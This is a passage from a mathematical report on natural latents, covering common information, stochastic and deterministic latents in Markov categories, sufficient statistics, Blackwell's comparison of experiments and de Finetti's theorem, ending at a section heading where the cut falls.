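The idea comes from information theory. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), Gács and Körner posed a strict version of the question in 1973. They counted information as shared by two random variables only if either variable alone determines it. If K is all the information shared in this sense, the *Gács–Körner common information* is its entropy H(K), the average number of bits needed to specify K.

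A natural latent exists exactly when the common part K mediates. If K mediates, it is natural, because it is also redundant. Conversely, a natural latent determines every redundant latent, so it must be K up to relabelling. The same argument works outside finite probability. In any Markov category where the hidden step holds, a natural latent is the same thing as a common part that mediates.

The condition can also be stated in bits. The *mutual information* I(X1; X2) is the average number of bits that one observable provides about the other, and it is 0 exactly when they are independent. A LessWrong post, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, uses this fact to restate the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. For existence, the corresponding calculation, done here, is

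I(X1; X2) = I(K; X2) + I(X1; X2 | K) = H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K).

The first equality holds because X1 determines K, so we can count the information in K first and then whatever X1 adds. The second holds because X2 determines K. The last term is 0 exactly when K mediates, so a natural latent exists exactly when the common information equals the mutual information. In both tables above, H(K) is 1 bit. The mutual information is also 1 bit in the table that splits, but about 1.10 bits in the other.

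For the noisy bit, the table's entries are 0.41 and 0.09. None are zero, so all the rows and columns form one group, K is constant, and H(K) = 0. The mutual information is about 0.32 bits, which exceeds H(K), so no exact natural latent exists, even though the model contains a latent L that explains the correlation.

Exact common information is also sensitive to noise. Two copies of a fair bit have 1 bit of common information. If the copies disagree with probability 0.001, their mutual information falls only to about 0.989 bits, but their common information drops to 0. Karakasis and Saad note that it is zero for most distributions of practical interest. The exact theorems about Alice and Bob are therefore mainly useful as a guide to the approximate ones.

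Conserved quantities are an important exception. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain in which, over a long period, one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed, while the starting value of the rest has almost no effect on its final value. The fixed component is then approximately a natural latent between the initial and final states. It is exactly natural if it never changes and the starting value of the rest has no effect on its final value. If some effect remains, the joint table can resemble the one above that does not split. If the "fixed" component can occasionally change to any other value, the table may have no zeros, and then the common part is constant.

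### The intersection rule

The zeros in the table matter because of a rule for conditional independence called *intersection*, which is not one of the semigraphoid rules:

if A ⊥ B | (C, D) and A ⊥ C | (B, D), then A ⊥ (B, C) | D.

Let A be a latent Λ, let B and C be the observables X1 and X2, and let D be trivial. The premises are then that neither observable gives further information about Λ once we know the other. The rule implies that the two observables together give no information about Λ.

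This is correct when every pair of values has positive probability. The premises then give

P(λ|x1) = P(λ|x1, x2) = P(λ|x2)

for every pair. If we hold x2 fixed and vary x1, the right-hand side stays the same, so P(λ|x1) is the same for every x1. Hence Λ is independent of X1, and by the first equality it is independent of the pair.

When some pairs are impossible, the equation holds only for the possible ones, so the argument connects only values in the same block. For example, let Λ, X1 and X2 be three copies of one fair bit. Each premise holds because either observable determines Λ, but the conclusion is false.

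This counterexample works in every Markov category that contains any randomness. If we make three copies of a state p, both premises hold, and the conclusion would require copy ∘ p = p ⊗ p, which is the definition of a deterministic state. So no general axiom about conditionals or causality can make the intersection rule hold.

Any non-constant natural latent is a counterexample to intersection. The latent is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so it is independent of each observable given the other. If intersection applied, the latent would be independent of the variables that determine it, and so would be constant. In finite probability, the premises imply the weaker conclusion Λ ⊥ (X1, X2) | K, where K is the common part of X1 and X2. So when D is trivial, intersection holds for X1, X2 and every latent if and only if K is constant.

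Statisticians often give every outcome a positive probability, for instance by adding noise to each measurement. This modelling choice rules out exact natural latents, except for the constant one that exists when the observables are independent.

### Latents with added noise

A *stochastic natural latent* satisfies three conditions: X1 ⊥ X2 | Λ, Λ ⊥ X2 | X1 and Λ ⊥ X1 | X2. The first is mediation. The other two are the premises of the intersection rule, and they replace the requirement that each observable determine Λ. Each observable alone must give the same information about Λ as both together, but that information may be incomplete.

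The simplest example is the block label with independent noise attached. In the running example, let Λ = (B, N), where N is a coin flip independent of everything else. The observables do not reveal N, either separately or together, so all three conditions hold.

Because of the noise, the latent is not unique. If Alice's latent is (B, N) and Bob's is (B, M), with separate coins N and M, neither latent is a function of the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* argues that uniqueness makes a natural latent an obvious one for agents to converge on when they want to communicate. It also notes a drawback of assuming determinism from the start, since the technique of resampling a latent is then no longer available.

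The three conditions are symmetric, since each variable mediates between the other two. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, this makes stochastic natural latents relatively easy to look for in data. One can search for triples of variables with this property and then compute the deterministic constraint between them.

Another notion of common information explains what is special about these latents. Karakasis and Saad contrast the Gács–Körner question with one that Wyner asked two years later, about how much information a latent must carry to make two variables independent. For any mediator, the chain rule for mutual information gives

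I(Λ; X1, X2) = I(X1; X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2).

So a mediator always carries at least as much information about the observables as they carry about each other, and it is a stochastic natural latent exactly when the two amounts are equal. For the noisy bit, L carries about 0.74 bits about the two observables, but their mutual information is only 0.32 bits, so L is not a stochastic natural latent.

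Removing noise from a latent can easily remove information it needs to be a good mediator. The LessWrong discussion *$500 Bounty Problem* gives the example of a coin whose label states its bias, where X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in two runs of 200 tosses. The example treats the whole label as an approximately stochastic natural latent, and its first bit, which roughly says whether the bias is above one half, as a deterministic one. Either run usually reveals that bit. But among coins that favour heads, a high count in one run still predicts a high count in the other, so the first bit alone is not a good mediator.

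### Distributions as values

We can remove the noise more reliably by replacing the latent Λ with its *posterior*, the distribution of Λ given what we have observed. Suppose the coin N in the latent (B, N) is 1 with probability 0.3. If we observe from X1 that B = 0, the posterior gives probability 0.7 to (0, 0) and 0.3 to (0, 1). If we observe that B = 1, it gives 0.7 to (1, 0) and 0.3 to (1, 1). These are the only two possible posteriors, and knowing which one we have is the same as knowing B.

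To use a posterior as a latent in a Markov category, we need an object whose values are distributions. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2020), in *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability*, define a *distribution object* for X as an object PX with a *sampling map* samp : PX → X that has the following property. For every morphism f : A → X, there is exactly one deterministic morphism f♯ : A → PX with

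f = samp ∘ f♯.

Any random process can be separated into a calculation followed by a draw. For the noisy wire that flips a bit with probability 1/4, f♯ sends 0 to the distribution (3/4, 1/4) and 1 to (1/4, 3/4). The sampling map then draws a bit from the resulting distribution.

Uniqueness fails without the word "deterministic", because we could run the noisy wire first and then return the distribution concentrated on its output. Sampling from this distribution would also reproduce f, but the distribution itself would be random.

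Several familiar operations follow from the definition:

- If A is the unit object, f is a state of X and f♯ is a deterministic state of PX. Distributions on X thus correspond to points of PX.
- If f is the identity on X, f♯ is a map δ : X → PX that sends each value to the distribution concentrated on it. Sampling afterwards returns the original value.
- A distribution over distributions can be averaged into a single distribution. The map PPX → PX that does this comes from sampling the inner distribution.

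A Markov category is *representable* if every object has a distribution object. Fritz and colleagues prove that such a category can be rebuilt from its deterministic morphisms and the operation P, which sends each object to its distribution object. This is modeled on Giry's construction of Markov kernels from spaces of probability measures.

BorelStoch is representable, where PX is the space of probability measures on X. FinStoch is not representable because a two-element set has infinitely many distributions, while any object of FinStoch has only finitely many points.

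Latents also require that if two processes f and g are almost surely equal, then f♯ and g♯ are too. Fritz and colleagues call a representable category *a.s.-compatibly representable* if this always holds. It holds in BorelStoch because countably many events are enough to distinguish any two probability measures. For each of these events, f and g give the same probability except on a set of inputs of probability 0, and the union of these countably many sets also has probability 0.

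Stoch has the property too, even though its sigma-algebras may need uncountably many generating events. The argument, worked out for this report, is that any single event in PX depends on the probabilities of only countably many events in X, and almost sure equality in Stoch is checked one event at a time. The same observation shows that every deterministic morphism into PX is an ordinary measurable function, so the spaces of probability measures are distribution objects in Stoch.

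### From stochastic to deterministic

Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent, with joint state ω. The conditions Λ ⊥ X2 | X1 and Λ ⊥ X1 | X2 give processes c1 : X1 → Λ and c2 : X2 → Λ. The following proof, also worked out for this report, constructs a deterministic natural latent Q from Λ.

1. **The posteriors agree.** The two conditions give
 ω(ℓ, x1, x2) = c1(ℓ|x1) ω(x1, x2) = c2(ℓ|x2) ω(x1, x2).
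 So running c1 on X1 is almost surely equal to running c2 on X2. By compatibility, c1♯(X1) and c2♯(X2) are almost surely equal too. Let Q be this shared posterior. It is a function of each observable, so it is redundant.
2. **The posterior accounts for everything X1 says about Λ.** Since c1 = samp ∘ c1♯, we can produce Λ by sampling from Q without looking at X1 again. Hence X1 ⊥ Λ | Q.
3. **Weak union.** Since Q is a function of X2, mediation gives X1 ⊥ (X2, Q) | Λ. Moving Q into the conditioning set gives X1 ⊥ X2 | (Λ, Q).
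4. **Contraction.** Steps 2 and 3 together give X1 ⊥ (X2, Λ) | Q. Discarding Λ leaves X1 ⊥ X2 | Q, so Q mediates.

Step 1 can fail for other mediators, such as L in the noisy bit example. Given X1 = 0, the posterior for L is (0.9, 0.1), and given X2 = 1 it is (0.1, 0.9). These two observations occur together with probability 0.09, so the posteriors do not agree almost surely.

As written, the proof needs compatible distribution objects for step 1 and conditionals for the next two steps. Step 2 needs a conditional of X1 given Q, and weak union needs conditionals in general. Both can be avoided. Let f1 and f2 be the processes by which Λ produces X1 and X2. If we compute Q from X2, then Λ is a sample from Q, and f1 produces X1 from Λ without using X2. Discarding Λ gives

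ω(x1, x2, q) = (f1 ∘ samp)(x1|q) ω(x2, q).

If we compute Q from X1 instead, which by step 1 makes no difference to this joint state, the same argument gives

ω(x1, x2, q) = (f2 ∘ samp)(x2|q) ω(x1, q).

Discarding X1 from the last equation leaves ω(x2, q) = (f2 ∘ samp)(x2|q) ω(q). Substituting this into the equation before it produces

ω(x1, x2, q) = (f1 ∘ samp)(x1|q) (f2 ∘ samp)(x2|q) ω(q),

which is the definition of mediation. So the passage from stochastic to deterministic works in every a.s.-compatibly representable Markov category, including Stoch. It also works in FinStoch, despite the missing distribution objects. We can carry out the construction in BorelStoch, and since X1 has finitely many values, so does Q.

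Compatibility is harder to give up. Fritz and colleagues describe a representable category without it, in which the only weights are 0, ε and 1. The weight ε marks a conceivable outcome of negligible probability. Adding two weights gives the larger one, and multiplying them gives the smaller one, so ε · ε = ε. If an input has weight ε, the output distributions (1, ε) and (ε, 1) both give each output a joint weight of ε with that input. Two processes can therefore be almost surely equal while assigning different distributions to an input with nonzero weight.

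This category contains a stochastic natural latent with no deterministic counterpart. In an example constructed for this report, Λ, X1 and X2 are bits, with weight 1 when all three are equal and weight ε for every other combination.

- Λ mediates. Let it produce each observable by a channel that gives weight 1 to the value of Λ and ε to the other value. The product of the two weights is 1 only if both observables equal Λ.
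- The weights treat the three bits alike, so each bit mediates between the other two. Hence Λ is a stochastic natural latent.
- X1 and X2 can take any pair of values with non-zero weight, so only a constant is redundant.
- A constant does not mediate. Each observable alone gives weight 1 to both of its values, so independence would give the pair (0, 1) weight 1 instead of ε.

Conditionals do exist in this category. To find the conditional of Y given a possible value x, we take the weights ω(x, y) and raise the largest ones to 1. The existence of conditionals therefore doesn't guarantee the passage, and Stoch shows that it isn't necessary either:

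| Markov category | Conditionals | Distribution objects | Compatible with almost sure equality | Stochastic implies deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BorelStoch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stoch | no | yes | yes | yes |
| FinStoch | yes | no | does not apply | yes |
| Weights 0, ε and 1 | yes | yes | no | no |

Where the passage works, a stochastic natural latent Λ is a sample from Q, drawn without further reference to the observables, so anything in Λ beyond Q is noise. If Alice and Bob each have a stochastic natural latent, each can compute a posterior from the observables, and these posteriors are the same up to relabelling in categories where the hidden step holds. If the three conditions hold only with small errors, the posteriors computed from X1 and X2 are only guaranteed to be close on average, and the approximate version of the theorem needs a different proof.

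## Sufficient statistics and minimal summaries

When a stochastic natural latent exists, its posterior Q keeps what X1 reveals about the latent and drops the rest. Statisticians have studied summaries like this for a century, usually with an unknown parameter in place of the latent. Their theory gives another description of natural latents, and Fritz has restated much of that theory for Markov categories.

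### The classical definitions

A *statistical model* gives a distribution p(x|θ) on the data x for each value of a parameter θ. A *statistic* is a function of the data. If we toss a coin of unknown bias θ twice, the number of heads is a statistic. Given exactly one head, the sequences HT and TH are equally likely whatever θ is, so the order of the tosses gives no further information about θ. A statistic is *sufficient* if the distribution of the data given the statistic does not depend on the parameter, as in this example.

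The full sequence is also sufficient, but it is larger than we need. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic *necessary* if we can compute it from any sufficient statistic, so a minimal sufficient statistic is one that is both necessary and sufficient.

A statistic is *complete* if the only function of it that averages to 0 for every θ is 0 itself, up to events of probability 0. When θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the number of heads is complete, because the average is a polynomial in θ that vanishes everywhere only if the function is 0. Now suppose we know that the bias is either 1/4 or 3/4. The function that takes the values 3, −5 and 3 on zero, one and two heads has average

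(9 · 3 − 6 · 5 + 1 · 3)/16 = 0

under both biases, so the count is no longer complete. It is still minimal, since its three values favour the two biases in the different ratios 9:1, 1:1 and 1:9.

An *ancillary* statistic has the same distribution for every θ. If Y1 and Y2 are two measurements of a length θ with independent normal errors of variance 1, their difference is ancillary. Their mean is sufficient and complete.

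### The definitions without densities

For Fritz, a statistical model is any morphism p : Θ → X, and a statistic is a deterministic morphism s : X → V. The statistic is sufficient if there is a morphism α : V → X with

(id ⊗ s) ∘ copy ∘ p = (α ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ s ∘ p.

The left side outputs the data together with the statistic, while the right side keeps only the statistic and uses α to rebuild a data set from it. For the two coin tosses, α turns a count of 1 into HT or TH with probability ½ each. Since α does not take θ as an input, the same α must work for every θ.

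The other definitions translate as follows:

| Notion | Classical condition | Condition in a Markov category |
|---|---|---|
| t is minimal | t is a function of every sufficient s | for every sufficient s there is a c with t = c ∘ s, p-almost surely |
| s is complete | a function of s with average 0 for every θ is 0 | if g ∘ s ∘ p = h ∘ s ∘ p, then g = h, (s ∘ p)-almost surely |
| a is ancillary | the distribution of a does not depend on θ | a ∘ p = ψ ∘ del for some state ψ |

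Here "p-almost surely" means almost surely for every value of θ. In Stoch, Fritz's completeness condition is slightly weaker than the usual statistical one. It compares two processes, whose probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it tests only bounded functions. Statisticians call this property *bounded completeness*.

### Fisher–Neyman, Basu and Bahadur

**Fisher–Neyman.** The classical theorem says that s is sufficient exactly when the density factors as p(x|θ) = g_θ(s(x)) h(x), so that θ interacts with the data only through s. A general Markov category has no densities. Fritz proves instead that, in a *strictly positive* category, s is sufficient exactly when some α satisfies

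α ∘ s ∘ p = p and s ∘ α = id, (s ∘ p)-almost surely.

Strict positivity is the almost sure version of positivity. Fritz and colleagues later renamed it *relative positivity*, calling the original name an unfortunate choice. Causality implies strict positivity, so the theorem covers Stoch. Fritz recovers the classical factorisation on finite sets but leaves open whether his theorem also yields the general measure-theoretic version.

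An example with negative probabilities shows why the theorem needs the axiom. Let p be a single distribution that gives three values the weights 1, ½ and −½, and let s report whether the value is the first one. The last two weights cancel, so s reports "yes" with weight 1 and "no" with weight 0. If α sends "yes" to p and "no" to the second value, both equations hold. But s is not sufficient, because the second value occurs together with "no" with weight ½, while any reconstruction of the data from s gives that pair weight 0.

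**Basu.** If s is sufficient, s ∘ p is complete and a is ancillary, then s and a are independent given θ. In the measurement example, the mean of Y1 and Y2 is therefore independent of their difference. Fritz's proof has four steps:

1. Sufficiency gives α ∘ s ∘ p = p.
2. Applying a to both sides gives a ∘ α ∘ s ∘ p = a ∘ p. Since a is ancillary, the right side is ψ ∘ del, which we can also write as ψ ∘ del ∘ s ∘ p.
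3. So a ∘ α and ψ ∘ del agree when we run them after s ∘ p. By completeness, they are almost surely equal.
4. By sufficiency, we can produce the pair of s and a by running s ∘ p, copying the result and applying a ∘ α to one copy. Step 3 lets us replace a ∘ α with ψ ∘ del. The second output is then a separate draw from ψ, which is the independence we wanted.

This proof works in every Markov category. In a later remark, Fritz and colleagues connect relative positivity with Basu's theorem, but the proof doesn't use relative positivity. It also doesn't assume that a is deterministic, so the theorem extends to ancillary quantities that involve extra randomness.

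By Bahadur's theorem, if a model in a strictly positive category has a minimal sufficient statistic, then every complete sufficient statistic is minimal. Let s be complete and sufficient, and let t = c ∘ s be minimal. A process α rebuilds the data from s, and a process β rebuilds it from t, so α ∘ s ∘ p = p = β ∘ c ∘ s ∘ p. By completeness, α and β ∘ c are almost surely equal. A data set rebuilt from t therefore has the right value of s, so s is a function of t.

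The assumption that a minimal statistic exists is a real restriction. T. S. Pitcher found models without one in 1957. The following example of the same kind, checked here, works in Stoch. Let A be a set of positive numbers that is not a Borel set, and let the model contain these distributions:

- for each t in A, a fair choice between t and −t
- for every other positive t, one distribution that always gives t and another that always gives −t.

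For any single t in A, we can merge t with −t, leave all other numbers alone, and still have a sufficient statistic. A minimal statistic s would have to be a function of each of these statistics, so s(t) = s(−t) for every t in A. If we rebuild the data from s(x), the probability that the result is positive is ½ when x or −x is in A, and otherwise 0 or 1. This probability has to be a measurable function of x, but the set where it equals ½ is not Borel, so no minimal statistic exists.

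Fritz asks which Markov categories have minimal sufficient statistics for every model, and leaves the question open.

### A natural latent summarises both observables

To apply this theory to Alice's model, we treat X2 as the unknown parameter and X1 as the data. The joint distribution supplies a prior for X2, so we need sufficiency only almost surely. A function T of X1 is then sufficient for X2 exactly when X1 ⊥ X2 | T. A sufficient statistic is therefore a mediator that we can compute from X1.

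**A natural latent Q is a minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 and also of X2 for X1.** It is sufficient for X2 because it is a function of X1 and mediates between X1 and X2. It is minimal because any other sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is also a mediator, and so determines Q by the first claim. The same argument applies with X1 and X2 exchanged. This derivation is this report's own, and it holds wherever the hidden step holds.

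Conversely, let T1 be a minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2, and T2 a minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1. If each is a function of the other, T1 is redundant as well as a mediator, so it is natural. If both statistics exist, a natural latent therefore exists exactly when they are the same up to relabelling. Any sufficient statistic determines every redundant latent, so redundant latents are the "necessary" statistics that can be computed from either observable.

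For finite variables, *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017) describes how to build T1 by grouping together the values of X1 that give the same conditional distribution for X2. Agent-foundations researchers have used the same idea. *How to Throw Away Information*, for example, starts from an argument that a probability is the minimal representation of the query-relevant information in some data.

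In the earlier table that splits into two blocks, y1 has probability 0.4 given either x1 or x2, so T1 is just the block label. In the table that does not split, the conditional distributions given x1 and x2 differ, so T1 takes different values on them. T2 likewise takes different values on y1 and y2, and neither summary determines the other.

Even then, James and colleagues prove that I(T1; T2) = I(X1; X2), so we can replace both observables at once without losing any mutual information. They conjecture that, for any number of variables, replacing each one with its minimal summary for the rest also preserves common information. For the Gács–Körner version, this follows from the first claim. Suppose K is a function of each variable separately. The summary Ti mediates between Xi and the remaining variables, and K is redundant over the two, so Ti determines K. The summaries therefore have the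 same common part as the original variables.

In BorelStoch, the prior gives latents a minimal sufficient statistic, so Pitcher's problem does not arise. Let c be a conditional of X2 given X1, and let T1 = c♯(X1) be the posterior for X2, which takes values in the distribution object. Sampling from T1 produces X2, so T1 is sufficient. If S = s(X1) is also sufficient, some process d produces X2 from S, and c is almost surely equal to d ∘ s. Hence T1 = d♯(S), which is a function of S. This argument, also worked out for this report, applies in any category with conditionals and distribution objects compatible with almost sure equality.

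### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior on [0, 1]. Let X1 be the sequence of the first n flips and X2 the sequence of the next n, with N1 and N2 the numbers of heads in each. The bias mediates between X1 and X2.

A particular sequence of 2n flips with k heads in total has probability k!(2n − k)!/(2n + 1)!. It follows that X1 affects our predictions about X2 only through N1, so N1 is sufficient. After the first batch, the next flip is heads with probability

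(N1 + 1)/(n + 2).

Different counts give different predictions, so N1 is also minimal. By symmetry, N2 is the minimal summary of X2 for X1. For n = 2, the two counts have these joint probabilities, in thirtieths:

| | N2 = 0 | N2 = 1 | N2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 = 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| N1 = 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| N1 = 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Neither count determines the other, so no exact natural latent exists. The test from the previous section gives the same result, since the table is a single block without zeros and the counts are not independent. The bias, N1 and N2 are all mediators, but none of them is redundant.

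Longer batches make the counts less likely to match. Summing the joint probabilities gives

P(N1 = N2) = 4ⁿ / ((2n + 1) · C(2n, n)),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The result is 8/15 for n = 2 and only about 0.028 for n = 1000. The proportions N1/n and N2/n do get closer, but they coincide only in the limit of infinitely many flips.

The pooled count N1 + N2 is sufficient for the bias, but it can't serve as the shared latent because it isn't even a mediator. If the total is 2, for example, N1 determines N2. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a version of this problem in *Natural Latents: The Math*. The exact frequencies in a long series of die rolls, together with all the rolls but one, reveal the missing roll. A bias sampled from the posterior doesn't reveal it, because the sample is too imprecise to recover the exact counts. They write that the most subtle mistakes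 in using natural latents tend to come from this point.

A single number summarises X1 however long the batch is, but few models allow this. *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* studies variables that are independent given a parameter. If their sufficient statistic has a fixed dimension, the distribution must have a special form. This form lets us summarise the data by keeping a limited set of variables whole and adding up features of all the others. For coin flips, the feature is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and we don't need to keep any flip whole.

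### Completeness does not test for a shared latent

Bahadur's theorem looks like a possible uniqueness test for latents, because it derives minimality from completeness. Every natural latent does pass. If X2 is the parameter, a natural latent Q is an almost surely deterministic function of it, and Fritz proves that every deterministic morphism is complete. (His short proof carries over to the almost sure version.)

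But N1 passes as well. Suppose β(N1) has average 0 given every value of N2. Write b_i(θ) for the probability of i heads when the bias is θ. Multiplying the average given N2 = j by β(j)P(N2 = j) and adding over j gives

∫ (Σ_i β(i) b_i(θ))² dθ = 0.

The polynomial in brackets must be 0 for every θ, so β is 0. N1 is therefore complete and sufficient for X2, yet no natural latent exists. Completeness can confirm that a summary of X1 is minimal, but not whether X2 determines that summary. We don't need Bahadur's theorem for a latent that we already know is natural, because the first claim gives minimality without assuming that a minimal statistic exists.

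### Shuffles and round trips

A different part of the theory does give a test. Let e be the process that replaces a sequence of flips with a random sequence that has the same number of heads. Then e = α ∘ s, where s counts heads and α picks a random sequence with that count. Applying e twice has the same effect as applying it once, so e is *idempotent*, meaning e ∘ e = e. An idempotent *splits* if it has the form α ∘ s with s ∘ α = id.

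In *Sufficient Statistics and Split Idempotents in Discrete Probability Theory*, Jacobs (2022) uses this structure to restate the Fisher–Neyman theorem and shows that counts are sufficient for repeated independent draws. *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (2023) proves that every idempotent in BorelStoch splits. So if an idempotent e scrambles the data but leaves the model p unchanged, meaning e ∘ p = p, then splitting e gives a summary that the scrambling preserves. This summary is a sufficient statistic because the splitting satisfies both Fisher–Neyman equations.

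The round trip for latents samples X2 given X1, then samples a new X1 given that X2. In finite or standard Borel probability, **a natural latent exists exactly when this round trip is almost surely idempotent**. In the running example, the trip preserves B and redraws U, so two trips give the same distribution as one. For the noisy bit, one trip flips X1 with probability about 0.30 and two trips flip it with probability about 0.42, so there is no natural latent.

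The proof, worked out here, is easy in one direction. If Q is natural, the round trip redraws X1 from its distribution given Q, and doing this twice is the same as doing it once.

For the other direction, take any bounded function f of X1, and let ef be its expected value after a round trip from X1. Then

E[f · ef] = E[ E[f | X2]² ].

Let v = ef and u = f − v. If e is idempotent, then eu = 0, and the identity gives E[u | X2] = 0. Also ev = v, so E[v | X2]² has the same average as v², which is possible only if X2 determines v. Therefore E[f | X2] = E[v | X2] = v, which X1 also determines. Since this holds for every f, X1 determines the whole posterior for X1 given X2. That posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1, and it is redundant, so it is natural.

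### When Alice's latent is a random function of Bob's

The translation theorem is about whether Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. A weaker condition would be that Alice can simulate her latent from Bob's, perhaps with added randomness. David Blackwell's comparison of experiments makes this condition precise.

An *experiment* is a process f : Θ → X that produces data about an unknown hypothesis in Θ. It is *more informative* than g : Θ → Y if there is a process c : X → Y, called a *garbling*, with c ∘ f = g. Fritz and colleagues give an example with two tests for faulty metal rods:

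| | Safe rod passes | Faulty rod passes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation test f | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Weight test g | 0.72 | 0.45 |

If we run the oscillation test and then turn a pass into a fail with probability 0.25, we reproduce the weight test exactly. So f is more informative than g.

The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem describes the same order through posteriors. With equal prior odds, the probability that the rod is safe is 0.62 after a pass in either test. After a fail, it is 0.34 in the weight test and 0.09 in the oscillation test. Since 0.34 is a weighted average of 0.62 and 0.09, the posteriors from f are more spread out. By the theorem, one test is more informative than another exactly when its posteriors are more spread out in this sense. Fritz and colleagues prove a version relative to a fixed prior in every category with conditionals and compatible distribution objects. *Categorical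 algebra of conditional probability* (2025) calls the step of averaging some of the posteriors a *partial evaluation*.

We can treat the observables X = (X1, X2) as the hypothesis and each agent's latent as the result of an experiment on them. A garbling from Bob's latent to Alice's is then what we earlier called a morphism compatible with the observables. It may be random. For example, if Bob's latent is B and Alice's is the noisy latent (B, N) from the previous section, Bob can simulate hers by tossing a coin, but hers is not a function of his. Each latent is a garbling of the other, so they are equally informative, even though they are not isomorphic.

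The difference between "function" and "random function" comes only from this kind of noise. Suppose Alice's latent is a function of the observables and c is a garbling from Bob's latent to hers. If we run c twice on copies of Bob's latent, both outputs almost surely equal the same function of the observables, so they equal each other. Hence c is almost surely deterministic. The proof uses the hidden step and does not require Bob's latent to be a mediator.

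This suggests a translation theorem for random functions, worked out here for finite and standard Borel probability: **Alice's mediator is a garbling of every mediator exactly when it is a stochastic natural latent.**

- If her latent is a garbling of every mediator, it is a garbling of X1 and of X2. The first gives Λ ⊥ X2 | X1 and the second gives Λ ⊥ X1 | X2, which are the two conditions she needs besides mediation.
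- If her latent is stochastic natural, it is a sample from the deterministic natural latent Q. Every mediator determines Q, so Bob can compute Q and then draw the sample.

A stochastic natural latent is thus the least informative mediator in Blackwell's order. The two batches of flips have no such mediator. In particular, the bias is not a garbling of N1, because X2 contains further information about the bias.

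In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell remove the noise by putting a latent into "standard form", which discards whatever is independent of the observables. They identify this form with the likelihood function, a minimal sufficient statistic. Fritz and colleagues give the corresponding construction for experiments, the *standard experiment*, which replaces each result with the posterior it produces. They prove that the standard experiment is exactly as informative as the original, up to almost sure equality.

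Whether Bob can simulate Alice's latent may also depend on their agreed distribution over the observables. Fritz and colleagues give an example, based on one by Blackwell and R. V. Ramamoorthi, in which each hypothesis is a distribution over infinite sequences of the letters a and b. Under each hypothesis, the letters converge in probability to a or to b. One experiment outputs a sequence and the other outputs the limit. If we know the prior over hypotheses, we can choose positions in the sequence from which to read the limit almost surely, but no single rule works for every prior. When there are only countably many hypotheses, one garbling works for all priors. So if the observables have countably many possible values, Bob's simulation need not change when the agents revise their shared predictions.

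## De Finetti's theorem and latents over infinitely many observables

Two finite batches of flips of the same coin have no exact natural latent. If each batch is infinite, however, the frequency of heads is the same in both, and the coin's bias is an exact natural latent. More generally, any infinite sequence whose order is irrelevant to the agents' predictions has such a latent. Most of the argument comes from a theorem that Bruno de Finetti first proved for yes-or-no events in the late 1920s.

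### The classical theorem

A sequence X1, X2, … is *exchangeable* if its joint distribution stays the same whenever we reorder finitely many positions. For a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12. The flips are exchangeable but not independent, since independent fair flips would give 1/8.

De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. In the version for standard Borel spaces, a sequence is exchangeable exactly when there is a probability measure μ on the space of distributions such that, for all events S1, …, Sn,

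P(X1 ∈ S1, …, Xn ∈ Sn) = ∫ q(S1) ⋯ q(Sn) μ(dq).

We can therefore generate the sequence by drawing a distribution Q from μ and then drawing every Xi independently from Q. For coin flips, Q is determined by the coin's bias.

As Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021) explain in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, de Finetti regarded probabilities as degrees of belief and did not want to assume that a coin has an objective bias. He only needed people to judge that the order of the flips is irrelevant, because they then predict exactly as if the coin had a fixed, unknown bias. So Q depends only on the predictions Alice and Bob share, and it is available to both of them even if neither included it in a model.

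### The theorem in a Markov category

The categorical version assumes that the category has conditionals, distribution objects compatible with almost sure equality, and *countable powers*. Having countable powers means that each object X has an object X^ℕ of infinite sequences. Each process into X^ℕ must correspond to exactly one consistent family of processes that output the values at finite sets of positions, even when the process has other outputs too. Picking out finitely many positions must be deterministic. In BorelStoch, Kolmogorov's extension theorem supplies these powers.

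Write samp^(ℕ) : PX → X^ℕ for the process that copies a distribution infinitely often and samples once from each copy. Under the three assumptions, Fritz and colleagues prove that p : A → X^ℕ is exchangeable if and only if

p = samp^(ℕ) ∘ μ for some μ : A → PX.

The input A makes this slightly more general than the classical statement. If an exchangeable distribution depends measurably on a parameter, μ can depend measurably on it as well. For a state p, the proof has four main steps.

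1. A finite reordering can move any finite set of positions to any other set of the same size. Every infinite subsequence therefore has the same distribution as the whole sequence.
2. Let c : X^ℕ → X be a conditional of X1 given X2, X3, and so on. Reordering the later entries doesn't affect c, up to almost sure equality. By compatibility, the same is true of the deterministic map c♯ : X^ℕ → PX.
3. Suppose a deterministic f ignores reordering. By step 1, the pair of f(x) and x then has the same joint distribution as the pair of f(x) and x without its first entry. Applying f to the second member of the first pair gives two equal values, so it must do so for the second pair too. Hence f also ignores the first entry, and by repetition any finite number of entries. This applies to c♯.
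4. X1 is a sample from c(X2, X3, …), which by step 3 equals c(X3, X4, …). X2 is a sample from c(X3, X4, …) as well. So X1 and X2 come from separate runs of the same process on the same input. Continuing in this way makes the first n entries independent given the rest, and writing c as samp ∘ c♯ gives the theorem with Q = c♯(X2, X3, …).

For the coin with a uniform prior, c predicts the next flip from infinitely many others. It is the limit of the earlier rule (N1 + 1)/(n + 2) as n goes to infinity.

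### Even and odd positions

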